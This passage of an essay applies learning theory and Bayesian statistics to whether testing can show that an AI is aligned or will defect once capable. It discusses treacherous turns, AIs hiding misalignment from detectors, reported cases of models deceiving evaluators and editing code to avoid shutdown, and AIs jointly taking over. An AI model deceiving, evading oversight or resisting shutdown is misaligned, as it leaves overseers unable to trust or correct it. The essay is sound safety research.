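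A clean record also never changes the odds between alignment and a threshold that is still possible. The early evaluator thought A 2,048 times as probable as T(11) before she tested anything, and she still does after ten good stages, because those stages have only ruled out T(1) to T(10). The evidence doesn't resolve Goodman's riddle, so she relies on her prior to favour A over the thresholds that remain.

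Genin (2018) makes this point in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, replying to Fitzpatrick's complaint that learning theory gives no reason to trust the next prediction. He argues that any reason to believe a prediction is accurate must appeal to substantive assumptions, and that a subjective probability distribution may only disguise them. In the table, the assumption is the expected timing of treachery. An evaluator needs facts to decide which thresholds to admit at all. She might also be able to support the timing assumption with facts about what a system needs before it can defect successfully, but ten good stages do not supply those facts.

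### Does the probability have to approach 1?

With the early and long-tailed expectations, L(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so if the system is aligned, the probability of alignment climbs towards 1. The same happens with any other expectation that obeys an axiom called *countable additivity*, provided that p is above zero. Under this axiom, the probability that one of a countable list of mutually exclusive hypotheses is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Given that the system is treacherous, the probabilities of T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on must therefore add up to 1. For large enough n, the first n add up to nearly 1, and L(n) is the small remainder.

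According to *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024), the mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected the axiom because he thought it wrongly forbids a fair lottery with infinitely many numbered tickets. Requiring additivity only for finite lists allows such a lottery, in which each ticket has probability zero although some ticket is certain to win.

Suppose an evaluator thinks of thresholds in this way, giving treachery a probability of one half but each particular threshold a probability of zero. L(n) is then 1 for every n, so her probability of alignment is still one half after a million good stages. If she treats half of the treacherous possibilities this way and spreads the other half in the early pattern, L(n) falls towards one half, and the probability of alignment rises towards two thirds but never passes it.

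The earlier reply to Arvan's counting argument was that nobody can spread probability equally over infinitely many hypotheses. That reply relied on countable additivity. Without this axiom, Arvan could give every hypothesis, including A, a probability of zero, and no clean record would ever raise A above zero. Misalignment would then be certain whatever the evidence, as Arvan wants, but only because the evaluator's starting probabilities had made the evidence irrelevant.

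Howson credits Lester Dubins with showing that giving up the axiom also leads to a serious paradox, which we can put in terms of thresholds. Suppose a treacherous system came from one of two training recipes, X and Y, and the evaluator thinks them equally probable. The thresholds follow the early pattern under X and de Finetti's lottery under Y. Whenever the system defects, the threshold it reveals will have had a positive probability under X and zero under Y, so she will conclude that the recipe was certainly X. She knows this in advance, yet she still gives Y a probability of one half.

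In his 1996 book, Kelly nevertheless sided with de Finetti, at least where probability is supposed to justify scientific inference. He objected that countable additivity assumes away part of the problem of induction. An evaluator who accepts it must be 99% sure, before any test, that a treacherous system will have defected by some particular stage. This is stage 7 for the early evaluator, 99 for the long-tailed evaluator and 990 for the flat evaluator. A sceptic about induction would deny that the evaluator is entitled to assume any such deadline. A defender of the axiom can answer that it does not fix where the deadline falls. But if the deadline might fall at stage one billion, the axiom is little help to someone who will see only ten stages.

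Kelly's objection is stronger for the question that defeats every method, which is whether a system will defect finitely or infinitely many times when every sequence of observations is possible. A theorem of Paul Lévy implies that an evaluator who accepts countable additivity must be certain that her probabilities will converge to the right answer. This doesn't contradict the adversary argument, because she gives a total probability of zero to the streams on which she would fail. Those failures count in learning theory, but she has in effect assumed that they won't happen. But *Bayesianism and reliable scientific inquiry* (1993) proves that an ideally rational agent can still take account of failures to which she gives zero probability.

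Few people would conclude that evaluators should stop using probabilities. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, described Kelly's book as defending the "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept of scientific method. An evaluator can accept Kelly's objection to the axiom without accepting that thesis.

### Are Bayesian methods as reliable as any others?

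A Bayesian evaluator counts as a learning-theoretic method if she conjectures any hypothesis whose probability is above one half and otherwise suspends judgement. In the basic model, this method is reliable if she accepts countable additivity and gives A and every T(c) a prior probability above zero. On the aligned stream, the probability of A eventually passes one half and stays there. On any other stream, the first defection proves which T(c) is true.

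The philosopher John Earman conjectured in 1992 that every problem with a reliable method has a reliable Bayesian method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cory Juhl proved this for problems with only two possible observations, such as "green" and "blue". His proof therefore covers records of "good" and "defection". The general case is still open.

Juhl's result guarantees only that some prior works. An evaluator who starts with p = 0, for example, will never conjecture "aligned", however long the record. Juhl (1996), in *Objectively reliable subjective probabilities*, therefore proposed restricting inquirers to priors that are reliable for the problem they face, if there are any. *Bayesianism and reliable scientific inquiry* shows that Juhl's guarantee fails for agents with bounded computing power.

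Juhl's restriction would exclude the flat expectation if thresholds above 1,000 are possible, but it would allow both the early and the long-tailed expectations, because both are reliable. One of these makes a defection at stage 11 about fourteen times as probable as the other does, so Salmon's objection to relying on convergence alone applies to priors as well.

A Bayesian evaluator also need not follow the natural projection rule. If she starts with p = 0.3, her probability of alignment passes one half once L(n) falls below 3/7. This takes two good stages with the early or the long-tailed expectation. With the flat expectation it takes 572, and until then she thinks treachery more probable than not. This does not conflict with Proposition 11, which is about speed and worst-case retractions, because the natural rule can be the most efficient way to find the truth even while its current conjecture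 is probably false.

### Defections that occur by chance

So far each stage has had a single verdict, but a real model may defect in a small fraction of its runs at a given stage. Suppose the runs are independent and each has the same probability r of defection. The chance of seeing no defections in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance is 0.05 when r is just under 0.001. An evaluator who sees no defections in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

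This means that if the rate were 0.1% or higher, 3,000 clean runs would have had a less than 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, since that would again require a prior. If she thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 1%, 3,000 clean runs make her practically certain that it is zero. If she thinks it is equally likely to be zero or one in a million, they raise her probability of zero only from 0.5 to 0.501.

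A rate of 0.1% may also be far too high. A model used a million times a day could defect a thousand times a day and still be within the bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

The calculation is easy to misuse in two ways. The first is to treat runs as independent when they are not. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and whether the model defects depends entirely on the scenario. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%. The second is to repeat the test until the model passes. A model that defects in 0.1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing any one batch of 3,000, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen batches.

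Even a properly run test bounds the rate only for the stage and conditions in which it was run. It does not bound the rate in real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. It also does not bound the rate at the next stage, which may be quite different.

### Verification with a small chance of error

Once chance is involved, the original definitions of "verifiable" and "refutable" are too strict to be useful. A single defection still refutes the hypothesis that the defection rate is zero. But no finite number of defections contradicts the hypothesis that the rate is below 0.1%, because a system with a rate that low could still defect that many times by chance.

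Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, replace proof with a controlled risk of error. In their terms, a hypothesis is *verifiable in chance* if, for every limit α above zero, some method meets two conditions:

- If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the method accepts it is at most α at every sample size.
- If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the method accepts it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

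A hypothesis is refutable in chance if its denial is verifiable in chance. The original theory required a single method that avoided error altogether, whereas here the evaluator chooses how much risk of error she will accept and then uses a method that stays within that limit.

The hypothesis that the rate at this stage is below 0.1% is verifiable in chance. If the evaluator accepts it only when 3,000 runs contain no defections, her risk of accepting it when it is false is just under 5%. She will often fail to accept it when it is true, because a model with a rate of 0.05% has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a defection. With more runs, she can allow a few defections without increasing the risk of error, and her chance of accepting a true hypothesis approaches 1 as the number of runs grows.

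An inquirer cannot verify in chance that the rate is exactly zero, because rates close enough to zero give almost the same results. A method that accepts "zero" after 3,000 clean runs will do so every time the rate is zero, but also 99.7% of the time when the rate is one in a million. In Genin and Kelly's example, an inquirer can verify in chance that a coin is biased, but not that it is perfectly fair.

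A theorem shows that the hypotheses verifiable in chance are exactly the open sets of a topology in which two probability distributions are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to observable events. So A can still be pictured as a point that other hypotheses approach arbitrarily closely, though these hypotheses now have ever smaller rates instead of the ever later thresholds of the basic model.

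Kelly's characterization theorem also has a probabilistic version, which says that a question has a method whose chance of giving the right answer approaches 1 if and only if each answer is a countable disjunction of hypotheses that are refutable in chance. "Is the rate zero?" meets this condition, because "above zero" is equivalent to "at least 1/2, or at least 1/3, or at least 1/4", and so on. One such method is to answer "zero" until a defection appears, because if the rate is above zero, the chance that a defection has appeared approaches 1.

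Part of Genin and Kelly's proof shows how an evaluator can keep checking the results without accumulating risk. To verify that a rate is above some level b, their method waits until the observed frequency exceeds b by at least

√( ln(π²n² / 6α) / 2n )

where n is the number of runs. This margin shrinks slowly enough that the chances of error at all sample sizes add up to no more than α. The evaluator can therefore look at the results after every run, which the simple 3,000-run calculation does not allow. The price is caution. With α at 5% and 3,000 runs, the margin is 5.7 percentage points, so she would need about 200 defections to conclude that the rate is above 1%. The formula is there to prove that a method exists, and a practical test would need far fewer.

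### When more data make the right answer less likely

A method can converge in this sense and still get worse for a while as data come in. Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model's defection rate is above 1%, and she limits the chance of a false accusation to 5%. With five runs, she can accuse the model after a single defection, because a model with a 1% rate would produce at least one only 4.9% of the time. With six runs, that figure rises to 5.9%, so she has to require two defections. If the true rate is 20%, she would detect the problem 67% of the time with five runs but only 34% of the time with six, so she would do better to ignore the sixth run.

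Genin calls for methods that limit such reversals. Ideally, the chance of giving the true answer would always rise with the sample size, but this is impossible in typical cases if the chance of error must also shrink to zero. Genin proves that, for any α above zero, there is usually a method whose chance of giving the true answer never falls by more than α between a smaller sample and a larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weaker version that compares only samples differing by one observation, which would allow many small drops to add up to a large one.

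A method that limits reversals in this way must also obey the statistical form of Ockham's razor that Kelly and Genin derived from avoiding cycles. Suppose a method breaks this rule by answering "above zero" with a chance greater than α at some sample size when the rate is zero. If the method is convergent, it must become almost certain to answer "zero" at larger sample sizes when the rate is zero. Its chances of giving each answer are nearly the same at both sample sizes if the rate is positive but extremely small. "Above zero" is then the correct answer, so for a small enough positive rate, the method's chance of being correct falls by more than α as the sample grows.

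Under this razor, an evaluator may have a small chance of accusing a system that never defects, whereas an evaluator who minimises retractions in the basic model must never answer "treacherous" on a clean record. Counting retractions is also less useful when random variation can push an observed frequency back and forth across a limit, so Genin instead counts drops in the probability of a correct answer.

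### From one stage to every stage

Genin and Kelly's theorems concern repeated samples from one unchanging source, which at best describes a single stage. The table extends their definitions to a series of stages, assuming that runs are independent and that the evaluator can retest earlier models.

| Hypothesis about the defection rate | Verifiable in chance? | Refutable in chance? |
|---|---|---|
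| It is zero at stage 5 | no | yes |
| It is below 0.1% at stage 5 | yes | no |
| It is at most 0.1% at stage 5 | no | yes |
| It is at most 0.1% at every stage | no | yes |

The difference between one stage and every stage matters a great deal, unlike the difference between "below" and "at most", which affects only a rate of exactly 0.1%.

To refute the last hypothesis, the evaluator has to find a stage at which the rate is above 0.1%, and divide her risk of error among the stages. If she allowed a 5% risk at each stage, her chance of wrongly refuting the hypothesis could reach 64% after twenty stages. She can instead allow 2.5% at stage 1, 1.25% at stage 2 and so on, which keeps the total below 5% however many stages there are. She must also keep adding runs at the earlier stages, because a rate just above 0.1% takes many runs to detect.

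No method can verify from results at a finite number of stages that an AI's defection rate is at most 0.1% at every stage. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of correctly clearing a system that meets this limit, using results from the first n stages. A second system could have the same defection rates through stage n, then defect in half its runs from stage n+1 on. The two systems' results over the first n stages have the same probabilities, so the method also has a 90% chance of wrongly clearing the second system. Millions of extra runs at those stages would not reduce that chance.

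## What are long-run guarantees worth if the first defection is a catastrophe?

However many clean results an evaluator collects, the system may defect at the next stage. The natural projection rule then replaces "aligned" with the true threshold, and this counts as one retraction in learning theory, like any other. That is a reasonable way to count a mistake about emeralds, but in Bostrom's story the consequences of the mistake include whatever the AI does when it defects.

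### When the record stops at the first defection

On the stream for T(20), testers record defections at stages 20, 21, 22 and so on forever. But if the defection at stage 20 kills the testers, or leaves them unable to act on what they have seen, their record stops at that stage.

If the stream ends at stage twenty, every method meets the guarantee of convergence, even one that always says "aligned", because convergence only requires a method to be right from some stage on, and no stage follows the twentieth. A stricter definition could require the last conjecture to be true. The natural rule might meet it by switching to T(20) as the defection happens, but nobody could use the answer by then. Under either definition, the rule gave a false verdict at all nineteen earlier stages, when a true one could have helped.

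A mistake that testers discover in a sandbox adds as much to a count of retractions as one they discover during a takeover. Schulte left expected utility out of his comparison of methods, partly because it depends on each person's probabilities and partly because he wanted to study the aims of inquiry separately instead of merging them into one scale.

He did analyse a standard closer to what a developer needs, that of reaching the truth by a deadline fixed in advance. A reliable method can meet this standard if and only if background knowledge guarantees that the evidence will settle the question by some definite stage. Let d, the point of no return, be the first stage at which people could not survive or undo a defection. The developer needs the answer by stage d − 1. In the basic model, there is no stage by which the evidence is certain to settle whether A is true, so no method is guaranteed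 to give the correct answer by stage d − 1.

### Conjecture and deployment

Conjecturing "aligned" does not commit anyone to deploying the system. Suppose that deployment at the next stage gains 1 if the system behaves well and loses L if it defects, while holding back gains and loses nothing. If the probability of defection is q, the expected gain from deployment is (1 − q) − qL. This is above zero only if

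q < 1/(1 + L)

With L = 999, the limit is 0.1%.

The natural rule gives "aligned" after a single good stage. The evaluator with the early expectation starts with even odds on alignment. After one good stage, she thinks the probability of a defection at stage 2 is one in six, so deployment is worthwhile only if L is below 5. If L = 999, she should wait for nine good stages, even though "aligned" is the efficient conjecture all that time. As Fitzpatrick objected, efficiency is not a reason to trust the next prediction.

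Confidence in alignment is also a poor guide to deployment. After ten good stages, the evaluator with the long-tailed expectation is 92% sure of alignment, but her probability of a defection at stage 11 is 1 in 144, about seven times the limit. The evaluator with the flat expectation puts the probability of treachery at nearly 50%, but her probability of a defection at stage 11 is only 1 in 1,990, which is under the limit, so by this calculation she should deploy.

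Her case also shows why deciding one stage at a time can mislead. Her probability of a defection at the next stage rises from 1 in 2,000 at the start to 1 in 1,001 just before stage 1,000. It stays below the 0.1% limit, so she approves every deployment. Yet at the start she gave this policy a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Her approvals are consistent, because up to a thousand gains of 1 outweigh a 50% chance of losing 999. Someone who would refuse the whole bet has set L too low, perhaps by forgetting that a catastrophe would also destroy all the later gains.

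Small risks accumulate in the same way outside the model. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Between fifty and eighty-five independent deployments, each carrying a 0.1% risk, would produce a total risk of 5–8%.

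Waiting for more evidence helps only if collecting it is safe. The evaluator with the long-tailed expectation needs thirty good stages before her probability of a defection at the next one falls below 0.1%. If a defection at any of those stages would be catastrophic, she faces a 48% risk of catastrophe while collecting the evidence.

### Carlsmith's leap to dangerous inputs

Developers hope to avoid a catastrophic first defection by collecting their evidence where a defection would do little harm. Carlsmith calls the remaining difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes" in the sixth essay of his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" He calls a situation a *dangerous input* if an AI could successfully go rogue in it. Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs, but the only direct way to find out whether it would go rogue on a dangerous input is to give it one. If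 it does go rogue and people lose control completely, they cannot try again.

Carlsmith does not think this is always hard. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had it. He also notes that engineers managed to land people on the moon. His earlier essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. The first sip tests whether the water contains a deadly poison, but a drinker who is poisoned dies and can't learn from the result. People drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. In terms of the decision example, L is enormous, but q is small enough that drinking is still worthwhile.

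The disagreement is therefore about how far evidence from safe inputs can lower q. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do most of its tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power. Its developers train it not to press the button, but the training never includes a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether the AI will press the button when it first meets one, the developers can also keep fans of several other teams out of the training, then introduce them and see whether the AI still leaves the button alone. If it does, and it is not trying to mislead anyone, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

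They have less reason to expect it when the AI first gets a real chance to take power, because there may be no safe test that shares the features that make this situation dangerous. Carlsmith also expects safe tests to become scarcer. An AI that is good enough at manipulation could be dangerous just to talk to, and one good enough at hacking could be dangerous to run on ordinary computers.

Even if the first dangerous deployment goes well, later systems will face new dangerous inputs. But Carlsmith thinks a first success would be meaningful evidence for the developers' approach, and that the AI they had made safe could help with the next system.

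### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) makes the conflict between learning and survival precise in a theorem about reinforcement learners, agents that use rewards to learn which actions to take. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It may be in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those with traps it can never leave.

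An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward with probability 1 approaches the best achievable from its current situation. An agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal if nothing it could do would improve its expected future reward. Similarly, a method counts as having converged however many false verdicts it gave earlier.

The theorem also needs the "No Heaven" assumption, that in the agent's actual environment its prospects never approach maximal reward for ever. Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning that it stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with more than some fixed probability. For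 a capable agent in the real world, incapacitation would mean losing most of its power to act.

The main step of the proof is that the agent must try everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries a certain course of action in it only ten times. Another possible environment matches the real one exactly, except that the eleventh try would bring maximal rewards for ever. The agent never makes that try, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second one, it would miss those rewards every time the situation recurred, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often, for every finite length of time.

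Suppose one of these courses of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 1%, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries. Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average.

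An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either gives nothing forever, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent with suitable priors tries the second action early. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and it is better off not trying again. If the rewards were due to start at step 1,000, it will never find out. Cohen and colleagues think this behaviour is reasonable given their result.

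A gemmologist can safely keep looking at emeralds. But in the basic model, an AI developer who wants a guarantee of reaching the truth about thresholds must be prepared to keep running more capable systems for as long as the record is clean. If the system is treacherous, she will then bring about the defection. If she instead commits to stopping at stage n, she loses the guarantee, because she will see the same record whether A or T(n+1) is true. She also forgoes the benefits of later systems if they would have been aligned.

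Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it needs to explore. They proved that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The approach requires a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster while exploring. A pilot can mentor an agent learning to fly, but the developer of the most capable AI so far has no mentor who has already been through the next stage of AI development.

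### Could small defections come first?

The developer would be better off if treacherous systems always gave themselves away while they were weak. According to *Treacherous Turn*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since lies soon become complicated to maintain. On this view, an AI that tried to deceive people would do it badly at first and they would catch it, a scenario known as the "sordid stumble".

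The early-warning assumption excludes every data stream on which the first defection comes at stage d or later. In the basic model, this removes T(d) and all higher thresholds. If d is 8, seven good stages prove A. An evaluator who suspends judgement until then never gives a false verdict, and meets Schulte's deadline standard. The assumption works equally well if a system may behave again after its early defection, because that defection already shows that the system defects at some stage.

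The assumption has to be very dependable to justify deployment. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds on alignment, and thinks that 90% of treacherous systems reveal themselves before stage d and the rest defect at d. After a clean record up to d − 1, she still assigns a 9% probability to defection at stage d. To get that probability below 0.1%, she would have to believe that more than 99.9% of treacherous systems reveal themselves before stage d. Even if she started out 90% sure of alignment, she would have to believe that more than 99% do.

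The evidence for some early warning is strong. Mythos 5's attack on a real software maintainer in July 2026 was a serious defection that people survived and investigated. In *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes models in research settings that deceive evaluators and modify code to avoid being shut down. Goertzel was right that some systems misbehave in these ways while still too weak to do lasting damage.

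But the developer needs to know that *every* system that would defect at stage d visibly misbehaves before then. Known cases come from systems that testers caught, so they cannot show how many systems testers missed. No one has observed a system at stage d either, so the assumption, like A, is a generalisation about unobserved stages. It also fails in Bostrom's electrode case, where the AI has nothing to hide while it is weak, so testers have no clumsy lie to catch.

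A warning must also distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. Suppose 90% of treacherous systems commit a small defection before stage d, but so do 80% of systems that would never do anything worse. Seeing a small defection then multiplies the odds of treachery by only 1.125. Developers who tolerate occasional lapses because every current model has them may reasonably treat it as another lapse.

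*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this has already happened. People once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape, but when models did so in laboratory settings, the response was "a collective shrug". The supplement also argues that harm is unlikely to grow in proportion to capability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line. AI developers cannot yet explain a model's failures in such detail, so they might get a warning and still not know what to fix.

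The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes a position between these two. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. He also argues that AI systems are unlikely to lie in wait by hiding their abilities, because developers keep training them to do impressive things, and training selects against systems that don't. This makes testers more likely to know which stage a system has reached. It helps less with a system that shows all its abilities but conceals what it would do with them. Christiano expects no certain "fire alarm", and thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

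Some safety plans depend on early warnings. In one that Anthropic published in 2025, developers audit a model during training, look for the cause of any sign of misalignment, rewind the fine-tuning and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. But repeated attempts may produce a model that hides its misalignment better. Training a model against a detector can favour concealment. Using the detector only to check the result can too, but Carlsmith expects it to do so much more slowly.

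### Smaller steps and stronger defences

Smaller steps in capability make testers more likely to see an early defection if there is one. Suppose a system would start to defect at stage 5 and defection becomes catastrophic at stage 8. A developer who jumps from stage 4 to stage 8 sees the first defection too late, while one who tests every stage sees it at stage 5. In general, if defection starts at stage c and becomes catastrophic at stage d, there are d − c stages at which it would be visible and survivable. Steps no larger than d − c will always land on one of them.

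An AI that waits until it can succeed will not defect before stage d, so c equals d and no such stage exists. Testing a hundred intermediate versions would then produce a hundred good results before the catastrophe.

Smaller steps do not by themselves reduce the total risk either. Suppose a jump of ten stages carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Ten single steps might carry about 0.1% each. If L is 999, the limit is 0.1% for a step that brings the full gain of the jump, but only about 0.01% for a step that brings a tenth of it. Each single step would then fail the test as clearly as the jump does. Smaller steps reduce the risk only if developers learn something between steps and are willing to stop.

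*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* reports that Christiano expects each advance to add a little capability and come into wide use before the next. He infers that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence increases, so they will not have to carry good behaviour over from a weak AI to a very strong one in a single leap. This should help with problems that grow gradually, such as a defection rate that rises a little at each stage. It helps less with a system that defects only when it could get away with it, because its opportunities may change suddenly even if its abilities do not.

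Carlsmith therefore recommends that developers make an AI more capable while it is still confined, test it thoroughly, and only then give it options that would be dangerous if misused. The capability-stage model combines the increase in capability with the new options. He argues by analogy that if you give a kind person a chance to kill you and take your money, their behaviour is easier to predict when you have not also just given them a drug that greatly increases their intelligence. Keeping the two changes separate becomes harder once an AI is capable enough to be dangerous in confinement.

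Another way to make the first defection survivable is to raise d. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over. People could then recover from a defection and learn from it, as the theory assumes. But according to the essay, defending against very capable AIs may require other AIs, which could act together against people. They might not need to coordinate, since a war or one AI's visible attempt to seize power could give many of them a reason to defect within a short time, and the world might not survive all of those defections even if it could survive any one of them.
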